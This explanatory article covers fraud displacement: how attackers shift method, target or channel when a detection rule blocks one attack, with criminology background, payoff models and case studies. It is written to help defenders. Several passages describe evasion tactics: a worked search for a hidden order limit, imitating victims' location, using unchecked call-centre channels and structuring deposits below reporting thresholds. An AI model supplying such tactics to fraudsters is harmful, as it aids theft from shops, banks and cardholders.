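# How fraud shifts when a detection rule blocks one kind of attack

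## What is a detection rule, and what does it mean for fraud to be displaced?

Fraud displacement is a change in where, when, how or against whom people commit fraud, caused by a measure meant to prevent it. For example, fraudsters might open new accounts at an online shop, buy gift cards with stolen card numbers and resell the codes before the cardholders notice. The shop's fraud team writes a rule that blocks every gift-card order above $200 from an account less than seven days old. Losses drop within days, but some weeks later they are back near the old level. The fraudulent orders now come from accounts that honest customers opened years ago and that fraudsters have hijacked with stolen passwords. The rule still works as written, but these accounts are too old to trigger it.

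Airline ticket fraud shifted in a similar way. *Displacing big data* (Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, 2019) reports that stolen credit cards were once the main way to get tickets fraudulently. As detection of those payments improved, offenders turned to hijacking loyalty-point accounts, tricking travel agencies into revealing their booking-system logins, and breaking into business accounts.

### The parts of a fraud system

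A detection rule is a stated condition that triggers a block, a check or a review when a transaction or account meets it. It is usually one small part of a larger system. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control on a card payment. First, the payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is still active. Blocking rules come next. They run within milliseconds, before authorisation, and use only the information in the payment request. One such rule denies any internet payment through an unsecured website.

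Once a payment passes, the system adds the card's history to the record, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last one. Investigators write scoring rules by hand that use this fuller record. For example, a rule might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a purchase made within an hour of another on a different continent. A statistical model trained on past payments with known outcomes also estimates the probability of fraud. The issuer can block the card if the score is high, but by then the first payment has gone through. Finally, investigators phone cardholders about suspicious payments and mark each payment as genuine or fraudulent. The system then uses these labels as training data.

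A score decides nothing until someone sets a cut-off. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive one for a system that Amazon runs in production, where each order either passes or goes to a human investigator. Write v for the price of the order, s for the probability that it is fraudulent, m for the profit margin, d for the share of the price that the shop loses on a fraud it lets through, c for the cost of an investigation and f for the cost of annoying an honest customer. Passing the order earns v·m if it is honest and loses v·d if it is not. Investigating costs c in either case, plus f if the customer turns out to be honest, and the formula counts no profit on an order once it goes to investigation. Passing is the better choice when

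s < 1 − (v·d − c) / (v·(m + d) + f)

In an invented example, the margin is 10%, a fraudulent order loses 90% of its price, an investigation costs $5 and annoying a customer costs $10. A $50 order should then pass if its probability of fraud is below about 33%, and a $500 order if it is below about 13%. The cut-off never falls below 10%, however high the price. Butler and colleagues reject the cruder method of multiplying price by probability and investigating everything above a fixed sum, because nearly every expensive order would then be investigated, including honest ones.

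Financial institutions rarely turn a score into a decision through one threshold, according to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). The paper proposes dividing scores into bands and letting software act alone in a band only while there is enough recent, checked evidence that its decisions there are sound. People handle the rest, but the Handbook's investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them when too many prove false. Handing decisions to an AI agent instead worked poorly in the tests in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026). When the agent disagreed with the statistical model, it mostly replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. The paper suggests using such agents to gather evidence for a case, not to decide it.

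### Why teams write single rules, and what a rule costs

Even with all these tools available, it was reasonable for the team in the gift-card case to write a single if-then rule. An investigator can write such a rule in an afternoon, whereas a model needs labelled examples of the new fraud and retraining, and investigators cannot edit it by hand. Rules are also easy to interpret, as *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (2025) acknowledges while criticizing their inflexibility, so the team can tell a manager or customer exactly why the shop refused an order. If the rule works badly, the team can delete it. O'Reilly's *Fraud Prevention Evaluation and Investment* says the most popular arrangement among fraud departments is a hybrid, in which a team can keep a learned model as the base and add rules when things change quickly.

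Kurshan and Shen (2021), in *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection*, call rule-based techniques ineffective because fraudsters quickly work out a fixed condition, such as a flag on amounts above $10,000, and avoid it. A rule can still work well as a patch for a pattern that investigators have already found, but teams run into trouble when they rely on it to stop anything else.

Every rule also produces false positives, meaning honest customers whom it refuses or delays. Someone who opens an account in December to send a $300 gift card to a relative looks just like the fraudster in the example. A blocking rule needs no investigator, so setting the investigation cost to zero in the formula above gives a rough break-even point. On the same invented figures, a rule that blocks $250 orders pays for itself only if more than about 13% of those orders are fraudulent. This is why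 the Handbook calls for blocking rules to raise very few false alarms.

Displacement makes it harder to judge whether a rule is worth keeping. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 orders a rule blocks are fraudulent at first. After the fraudsters move to hijacked accounts, the rule might block only 20 fraudulent orders along with the same 700 honest ones. Less than 3% of the blocked orders are then fraudulent, and the rule seems to do little except turn away customers. But if the team withdraws it, the fraudsters may come back.

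Rules that raise alerts instead of blocking transactions outright take up analysts' time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, a 2026 paper, gives an extreme hypothetical example in which a rule-based system produces about 533,000 alerts a day and a learned model about 255. At an assumed 20 minutes per alert, the rules' alerts would occupy nearly 30,000 analysts and the model's 12 to 14. The model does not find most of the laundering, but it is useful because it picks out a small set of alerts that are likely to be worth investigating.

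Sometimes the better choice is to write no rule. Fraudsters like to buy airline tickets just before departure, when there is no time to confirm the payment with a bank, but many business travellers also buy late. Hutchings and colleagues point out that a company may earn more by letting some of this fraud through than by turning genuine customers away.

### Where displaced fraud can go

The vocabulary for describing displacement comes from criminology, and more from work on burglary and car theft than on fraud. In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five forms of displacement in a paper on crime prevention and "the displacement phenomenon". The idea reflected a worry that prevention might be futile. Gabor (1981), in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, describes a "hydraulic" picture of crime, in which offenders act under compulsion and a barrier can deflect but never stop them.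 Gabor also notes that displacement makes just as much sense if offenders weigh the pros and cons of a crime.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, built on that second view. They introduced "choice-structuring properties", roughly the features of a crime that make it attractive or feasible to a particular offender. Offenders are most likely to switch between crimes that share these properties, so whether displacement happens depends on which other crimes are available.

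Smith, Wolanin and Worthington (2003), in *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement*, applied the scheme to online crime and listed six kinds of displacement. Many of their examples were predictions, since they had no measurements of online displacement at the time, but later work has documented some of the same shifts.

- Place: after British banks introduced chip cards, card fraudsters might turn to countries that still used magnetic stripes, such as Australia.
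- Time: a fraudster can debit a company's account at night, when nobody is in the office to answer a verification call.
- Target: sellers of fraudulent airline tickets advised one another to buy through small travel agencies that could not afford fraud detection, as Hutchings and colleagues report.
- Method: where a bank examines only payments above a threshold, a fraudster can take many small sums instead of one large one.
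- Type of offence: criminals who cannot get past a PIN have kidnapped cardholders or threatened them at cash machines.
- Offender: new people take up a fraud after police arrest the old ones or after the old ones find it too difficult.

These kinds of displacement usually occur together. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, is surprised that most authors overlook this, since a burglar can easily change neighbourhood, tactics and hours at the same time. In the gift-card case, the fraudsters switch from opening accounts to hijacking them, which changes both the method and the victims. The shop's long-standing customers now lose control of their accounts.

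That change may make matters worse even if the shop's losses stay flat. Criminologists call displacement "malign" when the new crime does more harm than the old, and "benign" when it does less. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives a benign example in which a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur in another, leaving 50 fewer overall.

### Evasion, substitution and replacement

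The criminologists' "method" category covers two responses that a fraud team needs to distinguish. One is evasion, in which the fraudster keeps using the same attack but changes it so that the rule no longer fires. Airline fraudsters, for example, used to book one-way flights shortly before departure. One-way bookings then became a warning sign, so fraudsters added a return flight they didn't intend to take. The extra leg cost them nothing because the payment was fraudulent. In a study of a property-marking scheme near Ottawa, Gabor looked for a similar adjustment among burglars, who could keep breaking into houses but leave the engraved goods behind.

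Substitution means giving up the blocked attack for a different one. Moving from stolen cards to hijacked loyalty accounts is substitution because it requires different stolen data and skills. Whether a change counts as substitution is sometimes unclear, because it depends on how broadly one describes "the attack". A fairly practical test is whether a tighter version of the same rule would catch the new behaviour. If gift-card fraudsters start placing $190 orders, or wait eight days before they buy, the team can lower the rule's dollar limit or raise its account-age limit, though it will then refuse more honest customers. No sensible setting of those two limits will catch a hijacked account that is ten years old, so the team has to look for something else, such as an unfamiliar device or a recent password change.

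Replacement occurs when the old offenders stop and other people take their place. Smith and colleagues count this as displacement and call it "perpetrator displacement", but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can carry on. The narrower usage is more helpful to a fraud team because it separates two processes that can look identical in the loss figures. Smith and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Mativat and Tremblay of credit-card counterfeiting, which rose significantly between 1992 and 1994. The study found that the counterfeiters were quite different people from the criminals who altered stolen cards, and had specialised skills, such as fabricating holograms, that the others could not simply pick up. Without that finding, one could easily have supposed that the card alterers had switched to counterfeiting as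 the equipment became available.

A popular name for this is "whack-a-mole", after the fairground game in which a mole pops up from one hole as soon as the player hits another. Security researchers apply it to website takedowns, in which a hosting company or domain registrar removes a fraudulent site, typically one that imitates a bank to collect passwords. By 2016 it had appeared in the title of a web security paper by Chia, Chuang and Chen. Hutchings and colleagues explain that the name stuck because the sites tend to reappear soon after they are removed. Some return under a new domain name or with a "bulletproof" host that tolerates abuse, and some start imitating a different brand. Others return at exactly the same address, because the fraudsters had broken into a legitimate website and its owner never fixed the vulnerability. This last case is not really displacement, since the offender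 has changed nothing. The metaphor also implies that every blocked attack returns in full, but whether that happens has to be measured.

### When a measure protects more than it covers

A measure against crime can also reduce crime that it doesn't directly address, which is the reverse of displacement. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this spread of good effects to other places, people, crimes or times. Earlier researchers had given the effect names such as "halo effect" and "free rider effect", or had dismissed it as coincidence.

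Clarke and Weisburd identify two ways in which a measure can reduce crime beyond its direct targets. One is deterrence, where offenders overestimate their risk of being caught. After the operator of 80 buses in the north of England fitted live cameras to two buses and dummy cameras to three more, vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. At a British university, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 incidents to 65 in the year after cameras were installed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that the decline was just as large in the one car park the cameras did not cover.

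The other is discouragement, where the crime no longer seems worth the effort, whatever the risk of arrest. On a British housing estate, coin-fed gas and electricity meters had attracted burglars. The landlord replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the whole estate. This was probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a box of coins.

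Most of these cases involve physical places. Online, a fraudster can often test the limits of a defence with less effort than a vandal needs to inspect 80 buses. The closest parallel to remote fraud comes from a study of obscene phone calls in New Jersey. After the phone company introduced caller identification, annoying calls fell by about 20% even though only 1 to 2% of customers had the device, because callers usually could not tell who had it. Smith and colleagues suggest that stronger online identity checks might hinder money laundering as well as the identity fraud they were meant to stop. In the gift-card case, a fraudster whose order fails and who does not know the limit may give up on that shop's gift cards altogether, including the $150 orders that the rule would have let through.

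## How does a new rule change the attacker's best choice?

A fraudster whose gift-card orders suddenly start failing can try a different attack on the same shop, go elsewhere or stop. The simplest way to model this decision is to suppose that the fraudster compares what each option would earn. Write p for the block rate, the share of attempts at one kind of attack that the defences stop. Write v for the take, which is what the attacker pockets when an attempt succeeds, and c for the cost of making an attempt. On average, an attempt then pays

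(1 − p)·v − c

The attacker picks the attack with the highest payoff, which economists call the best response to the current defences. If every attack pays less than the attacker could earn by leaving this target alone, the attacker leaves. That alternative, called the outside option, might be honest work or robbing another shop.

The cost c includes buying stolen data, spending time on the attempt and reselling whatever it yields. The attacker bears it even when the attempt fails. Some models count punishment separately. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, subtract an expected fine, which is the chance of conviction times the dollar equivalent of the penalty. Similarly, money launderers in Ni, Zheng and Birge's *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) maximize the expected value laundered minus the probability of detection times their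 losses from frozen accounts and seized assets. The example below includes any such penalty in c.

### Three attacks and three rules

Suppose an attacker has three ways to defraud a shop and an outside option worth $50 per attempt. All the figures are invented.

- Stolen-card purchases bring in $200 when they work. The shop blocks 20% of them and each costs $20 to attempt, so the payoff is 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140.
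- Account takeover, which means hijacking an honest customer's account, brings in $300. The shop blocks 40% of attempts and each costs $60, so the payoff is 0.6 × 300 − 60 = $120.
- Refund fraud, such as claiming that a delivered parcel never arrived, brings in $120. The shop blocks 10% of attempts and each costs $28, so the payoff is 0.9 × 120 − 28 = $80.

The attacker starts with stolen cards. The fraud team notices and writes a card rule that raises the block rate on those purchases to 70%. The purchases now pay only $40, so the attacker switches to account takeover. The team then writes a takeover rule that raises that block rate to 70% too. Takeover now pays only $30, so the attacker switches to refund fraud. A refund rule then raises the block rate on refund claims to 50%, and refund fraud pays $32. No attack now pays more than $50, so the attacker leaves.

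If the shop loses exactly what the attacker takes, its expected loss per attempt is (1 − p)·v for whichever attack the attacker is using.

| Rules in force | Payoff: stolen cards | Payoff: takeover | Payoff: refunds | Attacker's choice | Shop's loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 | $120 | $80 | Stolen cards | $160 |
| Card rule | $40 | $120 | $80 | Takeover | $180 |
| Card and takeover rules | $40 | $30 | $80 | Refund fraud | $108 |
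| All three | $40 | $30 | $32 | Leave | $0 |

The card rule cut the payoff of stolen-card purchases by $100, but it cost the attacker only $20, because the attacker could switch to takeovers, which paid $20 less than stolen-card purchases had before the rule. In general, a rule costs the attacker no more than the gap between the blocked attack and the next-best alternative, so a rule can work very well against the attack it targets and still cost the attacker little.

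Making the card rule stricter would not have helped at that stage. Any block rate above 30% makes stolen cards worse than takeovers, and the attacker is just as well off with takeovers whether the shop then blocks 31% of stolen-card purchases or all of them. The extra strictness matters later, once the team has dealt with the alternatives. To push an attack below an outside option worth w, the block rate has to exceed

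1 − (c + w)/v

which comes to 65% for stolen cards, about 63% for takeovers and 35% for refunds. Had the card rule reached only 60%, stolen cards would still have paid $60, and the attacker would have gone back to them after the refund rule instead of leaving. Deciding how to spread detection across the attacks is therefore a different problem from making any one rule strong.

The card rule made the attacker worse off but raised the shop's losses from $160 to $180. The shop's loss equals the attacker's payoff plus the attacker's cost, and moving to takeovers reduced the payoff by $20 but raised the cost by $40. A rule increases losses per attempt whenever it pushes the attacker into an attack whose extra cost is larger than the payoff the attacker gives up. The main concern is therefore an attacker who had been ignoring an attack that would bring in more money but take more work.

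The refund rule worked only because the card and takeover rules were already in place. A manager who compared losses before and after each rule would miss this and wrongly conclude that the card rule backfired, the takeover rule helped somewhat and the refund rule was a great success. If the team had written the same rules in the opposite order, the refund and takeover rules would have had no visible effect, because the attacker would still have been using stolen cards. Losses would have stayed at $160 until the card rule cut them to zero, and the manager would have given that rule all the credit. For the same reason, fraud can return when a team withdraws a rule that no longer catches anyone, because without the card rule, stolen cards would pay $140 again.

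### Why most possible attacks never pay

A defender needs no rule against an attack that pays less than the attacker's outside option, and there seem to be a great many such attacks. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many of them have terrible security habits. They argue that an attack has to be profitable on average over everyone the attacker tries, including the people on whom it fails.

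Their example is a bank password that is the name of the customer's dog. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of customers, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. Florêncio and Herley then suppose that 100 attackers try the same attack and get into the same accounts, so each can expect a hundredth of the money. With $100 in each account, each attacker earns an average of a millionth of a dollar per customer tried. Almost any cost makes the attack a loss, even though it would work on some customers.

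A profitable attack can also never appear because another one pays better. For example, a criminal can hijack a banking session protected by a one-time password, but has to be ready when the customer logs in and must extract everything in that session. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals have little reason to bother while equally valuable accounts have only ordinary passwords. For a fraud team, the absence of an attack may therefore mean only that attackers haven't needed it yet, as with takeovers and refund fraud before the card rule.

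Defenders can easily underestimate an attacker's costs. Herley stresses in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need intermediaries to turn reversible payments into irreversible ones, and each intermediary lasts for only one or two uses. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million. Finding victims costs money too. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 to make a profit, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile victims than among everyone else.

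I would expect these arguments to hold up better for some attacks than for others today.

Florêncio and Herley considered it impractical for a criminal to read through a thousand hijacked social media accounts looking for hints of a bank username. A language model can now do this cheaply. When the cost c falls, attacks that used to lose money can become the next-best alternative even if the defences don't change.

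### When the attacker has nowhere good to go

With one attacker and fixed payoffs, displacement is all or nothing. The attacker switches if some remaining attack beats the outside option and leaves if none does. Across a population, displacement is full if everyone who gives up the blocked attack has such an alternative, partial if only some do, and absent if nobody does. The "hydraulic" picture of crime amounts to assuming an outside option so poor that no offender ever takes it. *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, disputes this even for professionals, arguing that bank robbers don't need a fixed sum from crime and, like anyone else, may have to settle for a lower income.

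Displacement can be close to zero, and some of the best evidence comes from a motorcycle helmet law. West Germany had required helmets on faster motorcycles since 1976, but thefts began to fall only after the government introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without one in August 1980. Someone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now needed to have a helmet with them, or they would stand out immediately. By 1986 the theft rate was less than 40% of its 1980 level, with about 100,000 fewer thefts a year.

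*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) uses thieves' motives to work out which crimes they might have switched to. A professional who stole motorcycles for resale could buy a helmet, so the law probably deterred mostly joyriders and people who needed a ride home. Cars and bicycles were the obvious substitutes. Robbing someone for the taxi fare would also get a thief home, but it requires violence and carries a heavier penalty. Annual car thefts rose by only about 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, much as they had been rising before the fines, and bicycle thefts fell by well over 50,000. The bicycle figure is less convincing because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984, which may have discouraged owners from reporting thefts.

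Mayhew and colleagues conclude that displacement is most likely when another crime serves a similar purpose without much more risk or effort. When Britain introduced steering-column locks on new cars in 1971, thefts of older, unprotected cars rose. An old car was almost as useful to a thief as a new one, but for someone hoping to ride home on a motorcycle, the next-best alternative may have been walking.

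### Switching costs

So far we have assumed that the attacker can change attacks for free. In practice, moving from stolen cards to account takeover may require new software, new suppliers of stolen data and practice. The attacker pays this switching cost only once, so whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much fraud they plan to commit afterwards.

Suppose that after the shop adopts the card rule, setting up for takeovers costs $2,000 and setting up for refund fraud costs $600. Takeovers earn $70 more per attempt than the outside option, and refund fraud earns $30 more. An attacker who plans fewer than 20 attempts can't recover either set-up cost and leaves. Refund fraud is the best choice for between 20 and 35 attempts, and takeovers are the best choice above 35. The rule therefore drives out the smallest operators and pushes the biggest ones into the attack that hurts the shop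 most. If three attackers plan 10, 30 and 100 attempts, the smallest leaves, but the shop's total expected loss drops only from $22,400 to $21,240.

Philippine importers faced a similar decision in 1990. The government used foreign inspectors to check the value of goods before they left certain countries, but it exempted shipments declared at under $5,000. Importers who wanted to avoid duties split their shipments or understated their value to stay below the limit. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May and to $500 in November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compares imports from the nine countries covered by the inspections with imports from other countries. Importers split and undervalued shipments less, but shifted to sending goods through duty-exempt export processing zones. The shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the covered countries, and Yang could not reject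 the hypothesis that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

Yang's model explains who should move. Let D be the duty an honest importer would owe, s the share of goods smuggled, k a measure of how fast the risks and bribes grow as s rises, and F the fixed cost of a smuggling method. The method pays

D·s − k·s² − F

The best share to smuggle is D/(2k), which gives a profit of D²/(4k) − F. Now suppose enforcement has raised k for the old method to k₁, while an alternative has a lower k₂ but a higher fixed cost. Switching pays when

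D > 2·√( k₁·k₂·(F₂ − F₁) / (k₁ − k₂) )

The model predicts that only importers with large duty bills will switch. The data fit this prediction, since displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. In the model, smuggling can also increase after a crackdown. If the alternative's k is lower than the old method's was before the crackdown, an importer who has paid the fixed cost will smuggle a larger share than before.

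Yang notes that earlier studies typically found little or no displacement. The Philippine result need not contradict them, because these importers were businesses with a lot of money at stake and a legal channel they could abuse. They were more like organised fraudsters than teenagers who steal motorcycles.

The defender can also give an attacker less time to recover a switching cost. Schechter and Smith show that if each use of an attack has a fixed chance of exposing it, and defenders then block it for good, the attack's total value is the profit per use divided by that chance. If takeovers each earn $70 more than the outside option and each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the method, they are worth $3,500, which covers a $2,000 set-up cost. At 4% they are worth $1,750, which is less than the set-up cost, so an attacker with no other alternative would do better to leave.

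### Limited skill and a mixed population

Attackers also differ in ability. Suppose one of them knows little about hijacking accounts and would have to hire help, which raises the cost of each takeover attempt from $60 to $160 and leaves a profit of only $20. After the card rule, this attacker skips takeovers and goes straight to refund fraud, and the shop's loss per attempt falls by about a third, from $160 to $108. Adding the refund rule would then be enough to stop this attacker, so the takeover rule is unnecessary.

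Skill probably helps to explain why offenders tend to switch to similar crimes. Hesseling reports that they also favour targets they already know. Evidence from car security also suggests that skill matters. Farrell and Brown (2015) found that better security reduced joyriding and other temporary theft faster and further than theft for resale or parts. Crime by adolescents also fell disproportionately, which fits the idea that novices give up more easily.

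A real shop faces all these kinds of attacker at once. Imagine 100 attackers who each make one attempt and all begin with stolen cards. Fifty are like the attacker in the original example. Thirty find takeovers too expensive, like the attacker just described. The other 20 also find takeovers too expensive, but have an outside option worth $100. After the card rule, the 50 move to takeovers, the 30 move to refund fraud and the 20 leave. Although four-fifths of the attempts continue in another form, the shop's total expected loss falls by almost a quarter, from $16,000 to $12,240, whereas the same rule made matters worse with a single attacker. The takeover rule then cuts the loss to $8,640, and the refund rule cuts it to zero.

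This also explains why a shop usually sees several kinds of fraud at once. If all attackers had the same costs, they would all use the same attack. Florêncio and Herley infer from the many coexisting ways of stealing passwords that no single one is best for all attackers. Böhme and Moore (2010) base their iterated weakest-link model on the simpler assumption that the attacker always exploits the cheapest weakness and attacks only when it is profitable.

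Crowding can split attackers between different kinds of fraud even if the attackers are identical. Those who move to takeovers compete for the same vulnerable accounts and may find that someone else has already emptied them. In the example, once competition pushes the average take from a successful takeover below about $233, refund fraud pays better and the next attackers choose it instead. If refund fraud becomes crowded too, some will leave.

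### When the shop's loss differs from the attacker's gain

Finally, we can drop the assumption that the shop loses exactly what the attacker gains. Thieves often have to sell stolen goods at a discount, so the shop can lose more. If a stolen-card purchase that earns the thief $200 costs the shop $400 in merchandise, the expected loss before any rule is $320 per attempt, not $160. If takeovers still cost the shop only what the attacker gains, the card rule still pushes every attempt into takeovers, but the expected loss per attempt falls from $320 to $180, so the rule displaces all of the attempts but only part of the loss.

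The difference can also increase the shop's losses. If each successful takeover costs the shop another $150 in support calls and lost customers, and stolen-card purchases cost it no more than the thief gains, the card rule raises the loss per attempt from $160 to $270. The attacker makes the same choice in both cases, because that choice depends on v and not on what the shop loses. To predict where fraud will go, a team therefore needs to estimate the attacker's earnings, and its own loss figures are a poor substitute.

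Those figures also leave out other victims. When the attacker in the example leaves, the shop's loss falls to zero, but the attacker may earn the $50 outside option by defrauding another shop. In a study of electronic engine immobilisers in the Netherlands, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) counted both the protection for cars with the device and the thefts displaced to cars without it. On that basis, preventing one theft cost about €1,500, a fraction of what it was worth to society.

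## How do attackers learn what a rule blocks and adapt to it?

The attackers in the examples above knew how well the shop blocked each kind of fraud. A real fraudster has to find this out, and can often do so by seeing which orders the shop accepts or refuses, since each decision gives some information about the rule behind it.

### Finding a hidden limit

Suppose the shop refuses gift-card orders above $200, and a fraudster knows only that there is a limit somewhere between $0 and $640. The fraudster can find it in the fewest attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time.

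| Attempt | Order | Result | Remaining range for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 | Refused | $0 to $320 |
| 2 | $160 | Accepted | $160 to $320 |
| 3 | $240 | Refused | $160 to $240 |
| 4 | $200 | Accepted | $200 to $240 |
| 5 | $220 | Refused | $200 to $220 |
| 6 | $210 | Refused | $200 to $210 |

After n attempts the range is 640/2ⁿ dollars wide. With a starting range twice as wide, the fraudster would need one more attempt to narrow it to the same width.

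The fraudster learns the most from the early attempts. After one, the fraudster knows only that $320 is too much, but after three, the fraudster can safely place $160 orders, which is 80% of the most that the rule allows. A cap on attempts therefore has to be very low to do much good.

Each failed attempt also risks the shop closing the account or the bank cancelling the stolen card. Four of the six attempts above failed. A fraudster with few cards might prefer to start low and work upwards, which takes more attempts but produces only one refusal.

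Noise slows the search down. If the shop refuses a fifth of the orders below the limit for unrelated reasons and lets through a fifth of those above it, the fraudster could try each amount five times and go with the majority result. That takes 30 attempts instead of six, and there is still about a 30% chance of getting at least one step wrong. But Hutchings and colleagues note that even intrusion detectors with a random element remain vulnerable to anyone who can interact with them for long enough.

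Delay also helps the shop, because it slows the fraudster's testing. If the shop takes two days to act on an order, six attempts in a row take 12 days. The fraudster can save time by placing several orders at once, but then needs 14 orders in two rounds of seven, or 63 in a single round.

Researchers have studied this kind of search since at least 2005, when Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticized earlier work for assuming that attackers knew everything about the classifier they were trying to evade.

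### Learning from frozen accounts

A money launderer can also learn from what happens to accounts already in use. In the model by Ni and colleagues, each transfer gets a risk score, and a regulator freezes any transfer that scores at or above a threshold τ. The launderer estimates τ as the lowest score of any transfer frozen so far.

This estimate can never be too low, because the regulator freezes nothing below τ. It starts too high and falls as the regulator freezes more transfers. For example, if τ is 0.5 and the frozen scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the estimate will be too high by 0.05 on average after nine freezes and by 0.01 after 49. The model makes this easier for the launderer than it would be in practice, because banks don't publish their risk scores. A real launderer would have to guess which frozen transfers had looked least suspicious.

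The launderer then chooses the next set of transfers by weighing the expected value laundered against the expected penalty and now also the cost of adapting.

Launderers can adapt in four ways: splitting transfers, changing their timing, sending them through other accounts, and replacing accounts that the regulator has compromised. Ni and colleagues simulated the first two on a synthetic set of 1.4 million transactions. They set the penalty for adapting at (α − 1)² + (1 − β)², where α is the factor by which the launderer splits transfers and β is the share of the original frequency that the launderer keeps.

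Against a fixed threshold, the launderer split transfers by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency to 65%, at a cost of 1.81. The detector's score on a standard measure of accuracy fell by 13.7%. Against a system that strongly rewarded banks for early warnings, the launderer barely adapted, at a cost of 0.05, and that score fell by 1.2%. These figures depend heavily on the cost formula, which is an assumption, not an estimate of what real launderers pay.

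### Getting round the checks

Many fraudsters never need to find a threshold. Hutchings and colleagues collected cases from their own research in which criminals got around systems that rely on large amounts of customer data. They deliberately left some details vague and did not try to measure how common each method is.

The simplest method is to use a channel without the checks. An online shop can examine a customer's device, internet address and browser settings. The same company may also take orders through a call centre, where it might not run a fraud detection system and would have much less data for one to use. Other fraudsters place an order that looks harmless, wait for the shop to approve it, then contact the shop posing as the cardholder and change what they are buying. Even if the check works correctly, it covers only the original order.

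Fraudsters also imitate their victims. Tutorials found on markets for stolen data advise buyers to appear to share the cardholder's language, time zone and location. In one experiment, researchers leaked the passwords of Gmail accounts they controlled. When the leak included the supposed owner's location, some of the people who broke in connected from nearby.

Attackers can also get information from insiders. One forum user offered to reward anyone with access to the software that check-cashing shops use, and another pointed out that a credit reporting agency was hiring. Spammers have also tampered with the data that filters learn from by submitting false votes on their own emails.

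Fraudsters who seek out poorly protected small firms, as the airline-ticket sellers did, have put a few family-run companies out of business. A large company's detection system can therefore protect that company while moving losses to businesses less able to bear them.

Hutchings and colleagues think businesses have some advantages over attackers too. A business knows far more about how its customers normally behave than a fraudster ever will, and many fraudsters can't run enough tests to learn how a detector works.

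### The $10,000 threshold

In the classic example of people adapting to a rule, the limit is public, so they don't have to guess it. Under a 1970 law, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from FinCEN, the US agency that collects the reports, gives the example of a customer who avoids a report by depositing $9,900 on several different days. This is usually called "structuring" or "smurfing". *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) reports that it had become enough of a problem by the mid-1980s that Congress made it a crime in 1986.

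Launderers who split deposits to evade a rule have to hire trustworthy helpers and set up accounts for them, as Ruehsen and Murphy (2024) point out in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash*. Banks are also good at spotting split deposits. Launderers therefore prefer to mix their cash with the takings of a restaurant, concert venue or other business that handles a lot of cash.

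The pandemic closed many of those businesses in the spring of 2020. If launderers had been relying on them, some should have gone back to splitting deposits. Ruehsen and Murphy tested this with ten years of monthly reports of suspected structuring. They found a lasting increase in reports, which they dated with a statistical test to June 2020 for money service businesses, such as check cashers, and to August 2020 for banks. The banks' reports had first jumped in April.

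The timing fits, but these are counts of reports, not dollars laundered, and Ruehsen and Murphy acknowledge that institutions may simply have started looking harder. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the banks' reports staying high after restaurants reopened, when launderers could have returned to their preferred method. Perhaps those who had already paid to set up a network of accounts saw no reason to abandon it.

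Banks also set their own confidential thresholds for deciding which transactions to review. Jensen and colleagues looked for signs that criminals had discovered the thresholds at Spar Nord, a large Danish bank. If launderers know a threshold, there should be more transactions than expected just below it and fewer just above. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of transaction sizes outside the range that launderers would alter, then used it to predict how many transactions of each size there should be within that range. They added up the excess below the threshold and the shortfall above it.

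They found no evidence of splitting, and the distribution of transactions did not shift when the bank changed a threshold. The test seems fairly sensitive. In simulations, it usually detected splitting when launderers had split as little as 0.1% of 250,000 transactions, or 0.5% of 50,000. It would miss launderers who kept every payment far below any plausible threshold, but they would be making many more transactions than necessary.

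Kurshan and Shen claim that fraudsters quickly work out fixed rules. This is clearly true of a limit written into law, but the Danish result suggests that it is not true of every limit. Enforcement probably matters as well. *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice* (Nershi, 2024) used a similar method on transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges and found that the level of suspicious activity varied significantly between countries.

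### Does a learned model escape the problem?

A learned model has no single limit for an attacker to find, since it may combine hundreds of features of a transaction, and its owner can retrain it as fraud changes. But the model can only use the features it has, and an attacker may be able to replace a feature that counts against them with one the model ignores.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied this with spam. They suppose that a spammer starts with an ideal message, the one they would send if there were no filter. If the filter blocks it, the spammer looks for the cheapest altered version that gets through. Earlier models measured the cost of an alteration as

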